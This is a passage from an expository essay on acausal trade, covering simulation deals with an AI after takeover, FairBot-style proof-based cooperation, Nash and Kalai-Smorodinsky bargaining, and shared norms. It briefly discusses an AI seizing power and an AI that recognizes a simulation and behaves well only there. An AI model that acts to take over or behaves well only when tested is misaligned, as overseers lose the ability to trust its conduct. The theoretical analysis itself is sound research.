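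Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that the AI, after winning, could also simulate many young AIs and reward those that simply pursued their goals. A young AI would then no longer have reason to think humans were simulating it. Bushnaq expected the outcome to resemble an ordinary negotiation, in which humanity's share depends on its chance of winning, however many simulations anyone runs. Matolcsi answered that running simulations takes few resources and that the rewards are what matter. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save Earth, so he thought the AI would struggle to offer more.

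Soares agreed that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible should value ten planets for each of a million simulated AIs as much as ten million planets for one. Matolcsi accepted this for an ideal reasoner, but thought the first AI to take over might not be one and might be swayed more by a high probability of being in a simulation.

Soares sees the proposal as a trade in which the humans who succeed give up resources to help the humans who fail. He doubted that they would have enough. The argument assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches that carry different weights. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of success is expressing ignorance, which doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in a fifth of the branches. Humanity may fail in nearly all of them. Soares calculated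 that if the successful branches had only 2^−75 of the weight, the survivors couldn't secure one star for the others by trading away their entire universe.

Matolcsi thought the weight could not be that small. Chance events affect who is born, who falls ill and whether a war stops computer chip production, and any of these might change whether humanity succeeds. Soares agreed that this was likely for branches that split off fifty years ago, since they would contain different people. But he thought people in more distant branches would have less reason to save us in particular, and many more doomed populations to care about.

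The two then continued the discussion in private, and Soares withdrew part of his case. He had argued that the simulators could not distinguish the AIs that really exist from the enormous number that might have existed, so their rewards would be divided among too many AIs to matter. He now accepted that an AI should take the offer if it can't tell whether it is in a simulation, and called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He also conceded that some aliens, and not a vanishingly small share of them, might save humanity as part of a reciprocal bargain.

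Soares did not concede that simulations were necessary. Powerful aliens could deal with the AI openly instead of deceiving it, and buy the humans, or a record of their minds, for more resources than the AI would use to keep them. The humans' fate would then depend on who buys them and why, and Soares expects the outcome to be strange more often than pleasant.

### Paying to read the other side

In many situations, the weaker side's reading accuracy depends on how much effort it puts in, although Soares treats it as a fixed fact about that side. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analysed games in which one player can give up some utility to simulate the other and learn what it will do.

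In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble invest it. If Bobble cooperates, they split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, it keeps the whole $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to run Bobble's AI in isolation first, and then invest only if it would cooperate. In thousands of dollars, Alice and Bobble get:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
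|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble would cheat, so Alice walks out and neither gains anything. Simulation doesn't make Bobble perfectly honest. If it never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and it would then be tempted to cheat. The game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, in which both choose partly at random:

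- Alice trusts blindly one time in six and otherwise simulates. A cheating Bobble then gets 150/6 = 25 on average, the same as an honest one.
- Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of 0.07 × 100 = 7 in stolen savings, the same as the simulation.

Alice makes $16,250 on average and Bobble makes $25,000, so both are better off than when she walks out. If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five-sixths of the time, but Bobble would cheat only 1 percent of the time. If the price rose above $20,000, she would do better by walking out. Walking out also remains an equilibrium at the original price, because Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation if she is nearly sure that Bobble will cheat.

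Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can help both sides whenever lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both would gain if the simulated player could visibly commit to an action in advance. In that case, if simulation takes few enough resources and a technical condition on ties holds, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than they could without simulation.

The boxed AI passes this test if the person would rather release a faithful AI than keep it locked up. The prisoner's dilemma fails it because the simulating player in this model always makes the reply that is best for itself, which against a cooperator is to defect. B would therefore gain nothing by showing A that it was going to cooperate. The result supports A's reading of B only if A can be relied on to cooperate when it sees that B will.

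In other games, the ability to simulate does harm. For example, two business partners can each make 100. One protects the money with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it, but would risk going to jail. If the second partner could easily simulate the first's choice of password, they could steal the money without guessing. The first partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would make the 100.

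Simulation can even hurt the player who does the simulating. In the game below, the first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row and the second is that of the player who chooses the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for the column player whichever row is chosen, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. But suppose the row player is certain to simulate the column player and then make the best reply. Left now gives the column player 1, because the reply is Down, and Right gives 2, because the reply is Up. The column player switches to Right, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

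These results assume that the simulation reveals even the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a reader who learns only the probabilities. Alice now considers lending money to Bob's robot. If the robot is honest, each of them gains 20. If it cheats, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Bob could build a robot that is always honest, but Alice would also trust one that is honest 99 percent of the time, and Bob would make more from it. He can keep lowering the robot's honesty to 83.3 percent, where Alice gains nothing on average from lending. She then has no profit to pay for the simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and trust collapses as before.

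This kind of reading provably creates no equilibrium better for both sides in any game where the other side sees the reader's move before acting, as long as the other side never picks a response when another available one would be better for both. A boxed AI fits this description because it acts after its release. If it had a source of randomness that the person couldn't predict, it could keep its promise just often enough to make release barely worthwhile.

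The reader does better when she has a middle option. Suppose Alice can also trust the robot partially, and the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. With partial trust, she and Bob each gain 10 if the robot is honest, and she loses 25 if it cheats. Once the robot's honesty falls below about 88 percent, she prefers partial trust, which earns Bob less than full trust. Bob therefore lowers the robot's honesty no further than that, and full trust still earns her about 6 on average. If simulating the robot reduces her payoff by a small enough amount, both can profit. Reading only the robot's probabilities also keeps a randomly chosen password private, so it can work better than full simulation when cooperation depends on privacy.

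All of this depends on Alice simulating the program that she will actually deal with. Kovařík and colleagues mention that the other side might supply false code or change the code after sharing it, and that a capable AI might recognize a simulation and behave well only there. Civilization A has no copy of B's program, so it can't simulate B at all.

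## Replacing simulation with proof

Suppose A and B did have each other's programs. If each program ran the other, neither simulation would finish, but a program can also read its opponent's code without running it. The simplest program of this kind cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's copy would then defect. Game theorists have known this since the 1980s. But the program compares the text of the code, not what the code does, so it defects against a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*.

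### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a more flexible program called FairBot, which reads the opponent's code and searches for a proof, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. If there is a proof, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The axioms are about numbers, but any program can be encoded as a number, so a claim about what a program does can be stated as a claim about numbers.

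FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because the axioms prove only true statements, so they can't prove that the defector cooperates. It cooperates with an unconditional cooperator because the proof that the opponent cooperates is easy to find.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find the proof it needs, and both would cooperate. The axioms are strong enough to prove this statement, "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, they therefore also prove that both cooperate, so each search succeeds. The two programs can also be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

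Whether a proof of cooperation exists is a mathematical fact, and Löb's theorem shows that one does. This rules out mutual defection, which looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation because two FairBots that found no proof would both defect. The result depends on what the program tries to prove. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch, Dennis and Russell studied a program that seems friendlier than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program both defect, because the same reasoning lets them prove that they will.

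They left open what happens when the friendlier program meets FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled this for a particular proof system. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into the friendlier program, and the same exchange turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the friendlier program cooperates.

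FairBot earns less than it could against an unconditional cooperator, so Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot. It cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. They defend exploiting unconditional cooperators by comparing them to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make a person much sicker, but almost certainly won't, and nobody thinks the person should infect their friends in return.

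With the usual payoffs, the three programs earn:

| | Against a copy | Against FairBot | Against an unconditional defector | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

### Payor's lemma

A lemma by James Payor gives a shorter proof of cooperation than Löb's theorem does. It uses two symbols that are easy to confuse. The notation ⊢ P means, from outside the proof system, that a proof of P exists. □P expresses the same claim inside the system, as a sentence meaning that some number encodes a proof of P, so the system can use □P as a step in its own proofs.

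The lemma says:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Let x be "both cooperate". In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if there is a proof that its members will cooperate, they do. Suppose two agents each follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that we are trustworthy in this sense". If □(□x → x) holds, each agent finds the proof and cooperates, so x is true. Anyone who has read both programs can prove this implication, so the lemma's condition is met.

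The proof needs two facts about □. If the system proves P, it also proves □P. And if it proves that P implies Q, it also proves that □P implies □Q.

| | Statement | Why it holds | For the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊢ x → (□x → x) | If x is true, anything implies it | If both cooperate, they are trustworthy |
| 2 | ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | From line 1, by the facts about □ | If they provably cooperate, they are provably trustworthy |
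| 3 | ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's condition | If they are provably trustworthy, both cooperate |
| 4 | ⊢ □x → x | From lines 2 and 3 | They are trustworthy |
| 5 | ⊢ □(□x → x) | From line 4, by the first fact about □ | They are provably trustworthy |
| 6 | ⊢ x | From lines 3 and 5 | Both cooperate |

Neither agent runs the other. The argument mentions a proof about a proof but goes no deeper, because line 3 already contains all the information required about how the agents decide. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch counts about six lines of logic for this route, compared with about eighteen for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The shorter route doesn't need the extra self-referential sentence used in the longer one, because the agents' own rules provide the self-reference. Critch also extends the result to three agents that use different proof systems.

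One reader saw a possible loophole, but it can't occur if the system is consistent. The statement □x → x is also true if x has no proof, because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. An agent that could prove that x has no proof would therefore cooperate, even with a defector. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that some statement is unprovable would also prove that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

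### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described may search forever, because a proof can be any length. Critch (2016) studied a version that considers only proofs of at most k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell report that most computer science graduate students guess that two copies of this version will defect. The students expect the search to fail much as a program does when it calls itself too many times, because each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof, within k characters, that the other will cooperate.

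Critch proved that the two copies cooperate if k is large enough. His main tool is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the system can prove, for all large k, that a certain statement about k is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the statement does have such a proof for all sufficiently large k.

This is possible because a proof about a search can use a general argument and fill in the value of k, instead of repeating the search. Writing one million in binary takes only 20 digits, so an argument about proofs of up to a million characters can be far shorter than a million characters.

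The published proof contained a mistake. Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found it in 2026 while checking a list of open problems. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues then proved a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and confirmed that two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate. Critch had assumed that the system can verify any proof with a second proof whose length grows in proportion to the first. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system and showed that it is enough. Nobody has calculated how large k must be for a standard proof system.

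A further problem is that the system may need a longer proof to show that a search has failed. For example, a program might search for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. It therefore defects, but no proof of at most k characters can show this.

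The difficulty affects PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot only if it can prove that FairBot would defect against an unconditional defector. That requires proving that FairBot's search would fail. The 2014 version does this by adding the axiom that arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues gave both of PrudentBot's searches the same limit of k characters and found that its behaviour depends on an open question about the lengths of consistency proofs. If the proofs it needs are too long, it defects against FairBot and against a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues had expected their results to hold for versions with limited searches "with the right parameters", which may mean giving the second search a higher limit.

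### Which method costs less

In *acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that two civilizations would do better to write out arguments about each other than to run nested simulations. He says arguments are much more efficient because they can refer to themselves without setting off an endless chain. Payor's lemma supports this as far as the length of the argument goes, since its proof takes six lines, while a simulation that keeps nesting never finishes.

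A program that looks for a proof by checking every string of a million binary digits must go through about 10^301,030 strings. By contrast, Oesterheld's simulating program needs only 19 simulations on average if it cooperates 5 percent of the time without simulating its opponent. However, defectors can sometimes exploit it, which they cannot do to FairBot. Levine notes that some researchers prefer simulation because it is more robust and easier to understand.

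A reviewer of Critch's essay made the same objection, and was "very much unconvinced" that proofs of this kind are the right model of acausal trade, partly because proof search is intractable. Barasz and colleagues had themselves warned that even the limited versions might need intractably long computations. Duclaux and colleagues also prove what each program would do if its search were completed, without running the search.

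They used agents based on Anthropic's Claude models to find those proofs, and the agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. This shows that a prover can find useful proofs without trying every string, but it doesn't yet give FairBot a practical substitute for its search. The argument for cooperation relies on FairBot finding a short enough proof if there is one, which an exhaustive search guarantees. If FairBot used educated guesses instead, its opponent would have to prove that the guesses would succeed.

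The comparison changes if both agents already know Payor's lemma. Checking a proof is fast, and they would only need to establish that their programs satisfy the lemma's condition. Critch's claim is most plausible in this case, but the agents still need to know each other's programs.

### What the proof predicts

If B runs FairBot, its code determines both probabilities A needs. B cooperates if A also runs FairBot, so p is 1, and defects if A always defects, so q is 0. These are forecasts of B's actions, and they are certain as long as the axioms are sound and B really runs that code.

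FairBot checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it, so it can't distinguish another FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. PrudentBot also checks how the opponent treats a defector, to test whether the opponent's cooperation depends on what the other program does. Barasz and colleagues proved that a proof-based program needs some check of this kind to cooperate with FairBot but defect against an unconditional cooperator. If it checks only how its opponent will treat it, it gets the same result for both.

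Even so, the proof may not capture what it means to base a choice on another agent's choice. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* wanted agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it, whereas in Löb's argument they cooperate because they have proved that they will. The commenter suggested a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, so does my opponent". This comes closer to comparing options, although it still treats a logical implication as a claim about what would happen.

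None of these proofs could start from B's goal and level of skill, because a faithful B and a treacherous one may share both. Line 3 of Payor's argument, for example, is a fact about how two particular programs decide.

Assuming that B would choose its program wisely doesn't help much, because two unconditional defectors are in equilibrium, just as two FairBots are. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Starting from eight programs, including FairBot, every population ended in full cooperation. That is some reason to expect successful programs to be cooperative, but the simulated programs could all read one another perfectly.

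### An agent that cannot read the code

Suppose A is much weaker than B and has no access to B's code. Duclaux and colleagues consider a player that can change what its program does without changing anything its opponent observes. They prove that if neither player randomizes, then in equilibrium such a player always makes its best reply to the opponent's action. In the prisoner's dilemma, B therefore defects, so A does best by defecting too, even if B can read all of A's code.

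They also tested partial knowledge of the opponent's identity. Each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It added up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total was high enough. When the required total was 80 percent, removing 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent led only to mutual defection. Removing 48 percent made full cooperation an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When the required total was 100 percent, cooperation required identifying the opponent exactly.

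The exact figures depend on the answers to open questions about proof length and on how the experiment measures similarity between programs. A bigger difference from civilization A's situation is that these programs start with a list of eight possible opponents and their code, while A has no such list for B.

Access to B's code might not be enough either. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about B has to describe B's program. If even the shortest description is longer than any proof A can handle, A can't prove anything about B. If A is a weak FairBot, it then defects, which keeps it safe from exploitation. A stronger FairBot on the other side can't prove that A cooperates, so it defects too, and no trade takes place.

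A strong partner could solve part of this problem by finding the proof and sending it to A, which would then only have to check it, as Fallenstein and Soares's agent checks proofs from a suggester it doesn't trust. But two civilizations without contact can't send each other proofs.

Levine mentions logical induction for cases where a proof is missing. It assigns something like a market price to each mathematical statement and revises the prices as new theorems are proved. By definition, no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. Before finding a proof, A could use logical induction to estimate how likely B's program is to cooperate. A would still have to know what B's program was, because the estimate would be about that particular program.

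### Uncertainty and larger games

Proof-based cooperation also works poorly under uncertainty. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, an essay from November 2025, explains that a small difference between two agents' proof systems can prevent cooperation, even if both agents are nearly certain that both systems are sound. Löb's theorem has no straightforward counterpart for probabilities, since someone can be confident that their beliefs about x are accurate while thinking x is very unlikely. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt, but the essay doesn't give a general method for making decisions with it.

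In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read each other's code, and tested how well models could predict and classify such programs. The models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs. This shows that agents can play these games without searching for formal proofs, though they lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

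The reviewer of *acausal normalcy* also objected that nobody knows how to extend the proofs naturally far beyond FairBots playing the prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty appears even in simple games such as matching pennies, which is the finger game played with heads and tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that when players choose proof-based programs rather than choosing heads or tails directly, the game has no equilibrium, even if they choose their programs at random.

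The prisoner's dilemma is also unusually simple because there is only one obvious way to cooperate. The agents in Payor's lemma must start with the same x in mind. If several arrangements would benefit both sides, the agents face a bargaining problem that Barasz and colleagues' programs can't solve. With three players, even a simple division becomes difficult. Suppose three agents can share a prize if at least two of them agree on how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. They can read each other's code, but that doesn't determine which split they should propose.

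## Forecasting the terms of an agreement

Suppose A and B are both willing to cooperate, and each knows that the other is. A still has to decide how many paperclips to make, and B how many animals to look after.

Economists have a theory that predicts the deal without predicting the negotiation. In 1950, John Nash proposed a rule that needs only two facts: which combinations of payoffs the two sides could reach together, and what each would get without a deal. The rule ignores who makes the first offer and how long the two sides haggle. Nash derived it from four conditions:

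- No other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- Two sides in identical positions get the same.
- The deal doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either side's payoffs, because payoffs for different people have no common scale.
- If the two sides lose some options they wouldn't have chosen anyway, they make the same deal.

Only one rule meets all four. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains,

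(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from the deal and d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs without one.

Suppose the two payoffs can add up to at most 12, the second player can get at most 6, and each player gets zero if they don't reach a deal. If the players divide the full 12, the product of their payoffs is (12 − u₂) × u₂, which grows until u₂ reaches 6. Nash's rule therefore gives (6, 6). The second player's limit makes no difference, because the players would have chosen an even split without it.

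In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, in which the limit does matter. Their rule divides the gains in proportion to the most each player could hope for, which is 12 for the first player and 6 for the second. The first player therefore gets twice as much as the second, and the deal is (8, 4).

Their rule avoids an odd feature of Nash's, under which a player can lose when the deals available to them improve. Suppose the best available deals lie on straight lines from (0, 20) to (15, 15) and from there to (20, 0). Both rules give (15, 15). Now suppose new options raise the limit to a line from (0, 20) to (20, 14). Whatever the first player receives, the second could now get at least as much as before. But Nash's rule now gives the second player only 14, at (20, 14), while Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each player about 15.4.

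Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compared the two rules as guides for agents who cannot communicate, and preferred Nash's. One of his reasons was how the rules treat players who share a goal. Suppose two civilizations want paperclips, one wants happy animals, and they have a surplus of 1 to divide between the two goals. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives half to each goal, as if only one civilization wanted paperclips. Nash's rule counts the paperclip share x twice, so it maximizes x × x × (1 − x) and gives paperclips two thirds.

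### When the two sides expect different deals

Each rule can be reasonably defended, so two capable agents may expect different deals. In the first example, suppose each player has to claim a payoff without hearing the other's claim, and both get nothing if the claims can't both be met. If the first player follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they claim 8 and 6. The total is 14, more than the 12 available, so they get nothing, although both wanted a deal and calculated correctly. If they swap rules, they claim 6 and 4 and leave 2 unclaimed.

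Players who use the same rule can still choose different deals if they disagree about what happens without one. If the first player would get 4 without a deal, Nash's rule maximizes (u₁ − 4) × u₂ and gives (8, 4) instead of (6, 6). When nobody is negotiating, it is unclear what would happen without a deal. Treutlein considers two possibilities. Each side might pursue its own goals, or each might carry out whatever threat would have most improved its bargaining position. If the players assume threats, the deal can leave one of them worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

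People who negotiate face to face can correct such mistakes. In one economic model, players take turns making offers, and each rejection carries a small risk that the talks collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the predicted agreement approaches Nash's. This supports Nash's rule as a forecast of real negotiations, but A and B can't exchange offers.

The agents would have to find the same rule by reasoning. Treutlein argues that an agent who looks for plausible conditions and finds a simple rule has some reason to expect similar agents to find the same one. Nash's rule is simple because it only requires multiplying the gains. Treutlein's searches also found more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival. This evidence comes only from economists on Earth, and Treutlein admits that the difference may be because Nash is more famous and published first.

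Agreeing on the payoffs may not settle what each side should do. In one of Treutlein's examples, each player can divide one unit of value between the two goals in any way, including giving 2 to one goal by taking 1 from the other. The fair result is (1, 1). The players reach it if both divide their unit evenly, or if the first contributes (2, −1) and the second (−1, 2). But if the first contributes (2, −1) and the second divides evenly, the result is (2.5, −0.5), and the second player would have done better without a deal. Treutlein expects such mismatches to be rare, because the even division stands out and because only one pair of actions leads to the agreed payoffs when returns diminish smoothly.

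Another of his examples shows the usual case. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Every unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. If one of them spends x units on Bob's goal, that spending is worth √(2x) to him, so the first units from each person help him most. When each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under Nash's rule, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, so she gets 11.3 and he gets 3.85.

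To work out their own part, Alice and Bob each need to know how much the other has and how quickly the returns to Bob's goal diminish. A is unlikely to know this much about a civilization it has never contacted.

### Cooperating with a whole population

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed a form of cooperation that doesn't require knowledge of any particular partner. He starts from a game by the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to give every other player $2 or take $5 for themselves. Each gets $38 if all of them give and $5 if all of them take. Someone who expects the others to reason the same way should give, and Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality".

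Oesterheld applies this to a universe large enough to contain many civilizations that reason alike but have different goals. He argues that each should take the others' goals into account, because its decision to do so is evidence that they will too. A then needs to estimate how common different goals are among such civilizations, rather than forecast what B wants. He thinks biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about this.

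Suppose that by cooperating, an agent gives up c and provides b to each of k randomly chosen members of a large group. If the members' choices always match, each can expect help from k others on average, so cooperating pays if kb > c. If each of the others is only slightly more likely to cooperate when this agent does, by a probability δ, the condition becomes

δkb > c

δ is the dependence between two agents' choices. With a single partner and the usual payoffs, δ had to exceed 1/3. But if an action helps a thousand others, each by as much as the agent loses by taking it, the action is worthwhile when δ is above 0.1 percent. So weak dependence can be enough to make a single action worthwhile when it serves a goal that many agents share.

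A can help one group of agents and be helped by another. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players who each either give the next player $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But a player who doesn't know their place in the line, and thinks the player before them will choose as they do, should expect to get $5 by giving and $2 by keeping.

In these games, everyone knows what cooperating means. Oesterheld also describes one in which they don't. Three players who think alike own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake:

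| | Owns | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | Vanilla is worth twice as much |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | Strawberry is worth four times as much |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | Both are worth the same |

All three players gain if player 1 ends up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. If player 1 sends player 2 some strawberry cake, player 1 can't tell how much vanilla to expect in return. The players know their decisions are linked, but they don't know which gift from player 2 corresponds to each gift from player 1.

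Oesterheld answers that everyone should maximize the same weighted sum of all the goals. If the weights differ, the agents miss gains from trade. Suppose A could still produce two units for B's goal by giving up one unit for its own, while B could produce one unit for A's goal by giving up one for its own. If A gives up 1 unit to produce 2 for B, and B gives up 1.5 to produce 1.5 for A, both gain 0.5.

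Treutlein would like the weights to give everyone the same gain, but he doesn't find a method that always achieves this. One candidate method rescales each goal so that all of them vary equally across the possible outcomes. He constructs a small game in which this leaves one player worse off than with no deal, so he uses bargaining rules instead.

### Bargaining with an unknown partner

Treutlein's model describes each civilization by its type, meaning its goals and what it is able to do. A civilization knows its own type and assigns probabilities to the types of the others. For two types and a large number of civilizations, a deal benefits a civilization if

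P(other type) × gain from the other type's help > P(own type) × loss from its own type's compromise

The loss occurs because a civilization that compromises should expect others of its type, which had been working for its goal, to compromise too. A civilization that is certain everyone shares its goal has nothing to gain from a deal.

In the best deal, civilizations spend surprisingly little on the goals of partners they think are rare. Suppose each civilization holds one of two goals and has one unit of resources, and spending x on a goal produces √x. Each thinks that any other civilization has a probability p of holding the other goal. In the best symmetric deal, each spends a share p²/(p² + (1 − p)²) of its resources on the other goal.

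| Probability that another civilization has the other goal | Share spent on the other goal | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When p is small, halving it cuts the gain to about a quarter. Each civilization expects fewer partners, and those partners each give less because they think civilizations with the first goal are rare. Treutlein credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, for instance if they are logarithmic.

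Treutlein assumes that all civilizations start from the same probabilities before learning their own types, and that everyone knows this. He isn't sure how much of the model still holds without that assumption. He also assumes that the agents follow evidential decision theory and that their choices depend on each other, but leaves open where the dependence comes from and how an agent could measure it.

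Assuming that the agents' choices depend on each other doesn't settle the terms either. Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best given what it implies about the others' choices. He proves that any definite plan is a dependency equilibrium if everyone does at least as well under it as when all agents pursue their own goals independently. In the first bargaining example, both (6, 6) and (8, 4) would qualify.

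These estimates are also circular. To choose its terms, A must estimate what B will do if A offers a certain amount. B is making the same estimate about A, and A's estimate may depend on how A has already decided to respond. Treutlein thinks agents therefore have to make some choices while still forming the beliefs that should guide them. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, connected this to his doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on such cooperation up to 2025, but adds that it is not one of the organization's current research priorities.

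### Norms that many reasoners would expect

Critch thinks that A needs even less information. In *acausal normalcy*, he argues that A should ask which norms civilizations in general would support, since many civilizations could then reward it at once. He considers looking for a single trading partner inefficient. He says moral philosophers have long been doing something like this search for widely supported norms.

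Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks this is why asking before entering someone's home seems more important than keeping up with fashion. On a larger scale, another civilization should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

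*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (Critch, 2026) sets out the argument in more detail, building on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow during the day, but the phone network fails before they settle where or when. Critch expects both to go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Each picks it because they expect the other to, so a place that is slightly more obvious than the rest becomes much more likely to be chosen. If ten random strangers join the game, he thinks the Eiffel Tower becomes an even safer guess.

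He then asks what would happen if beings from every kind of successful civilization had to call an action good or bad, each trying to give the most common answer and all knowing this about each other. Stealing is his first example. He defines it roughly as taking resources from an agent without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. He argues as follows:

1. The case for "stealing is bad" is easy to make. Any group with plans and resources needs some of them to stay in place, and so does any group of groups.
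2. The case for "stealing is good" is hard to make. A civilization that held this view would spend much of its effort guarding everything from everyone.
3. Many different minds would notice this difference.
4. Each would expect the others to notice it, and would therefore expect the answer "bad".
5. So "bad" is the most common answer.

"Bad" here means only that stealing counts against a plan, even if the plan is worth carrying out overall. Critch makes the same argument for the claim that trade is good when it benefits both sides.

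This has two gaps as a forecast of B's behaviour. The first is that Critch's conclusion is about what beings would say in an imaginary game, and he stresses that they may recognize a norm without following it. He mentions communities where everyone would have known they were expected to call premarital sex "bad", though most people were having it. A needs to know whether B will cooperate, and B's ability to name the norm doesn't show that it will.

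The second gap is that a norm in favour of trades that benefit both sides doesn't help A and B choose the terms, because (6, 6) and (8, 4) are both such trades. The norm against stealing gives more guidance, since it at least rules out some ways of treating the other side.

### Doubts about shared norms

Even the Paris example depends on who is playing. A reader who had lived most of his life in Paris first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame. He then asked a language model and got the Eiffel Tower in English and Notre-Dame in French.

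Human reasoners may make the same kind of mistake about the universe. The reviewer of *acausal normalcy* who doubted the role of proofs also expected human moral philosophy to contain biases specific to humans and to life on Earth. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals and have a norm against them that humans have never considered. The reviewer found it plausible that boundaries matter, but had so far seen little mathematical support for it.

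Critch accepts that people might project their own intuitions onto aliens, and he guards against this by asking what any civilization needs to function instead of what aliens might like. But he also describes how a simple argument could mislead us. Suppose 10 percent of beings call something good for a simple reason, 20 percent call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 percent call it good for a reason too complicated for humans to find. We might confidently answer "bad" because we found only the simple reasons, even though 80 percent of beings call it good.

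The answer may also depend on how the question is framed. One reader suggested asking separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, and expected some civilizations to call the second good. Critch replied that stealing between groups is still stealing within the larger system that contains them, but he allowed that beings might agree that stealing from outsiders is less bad.

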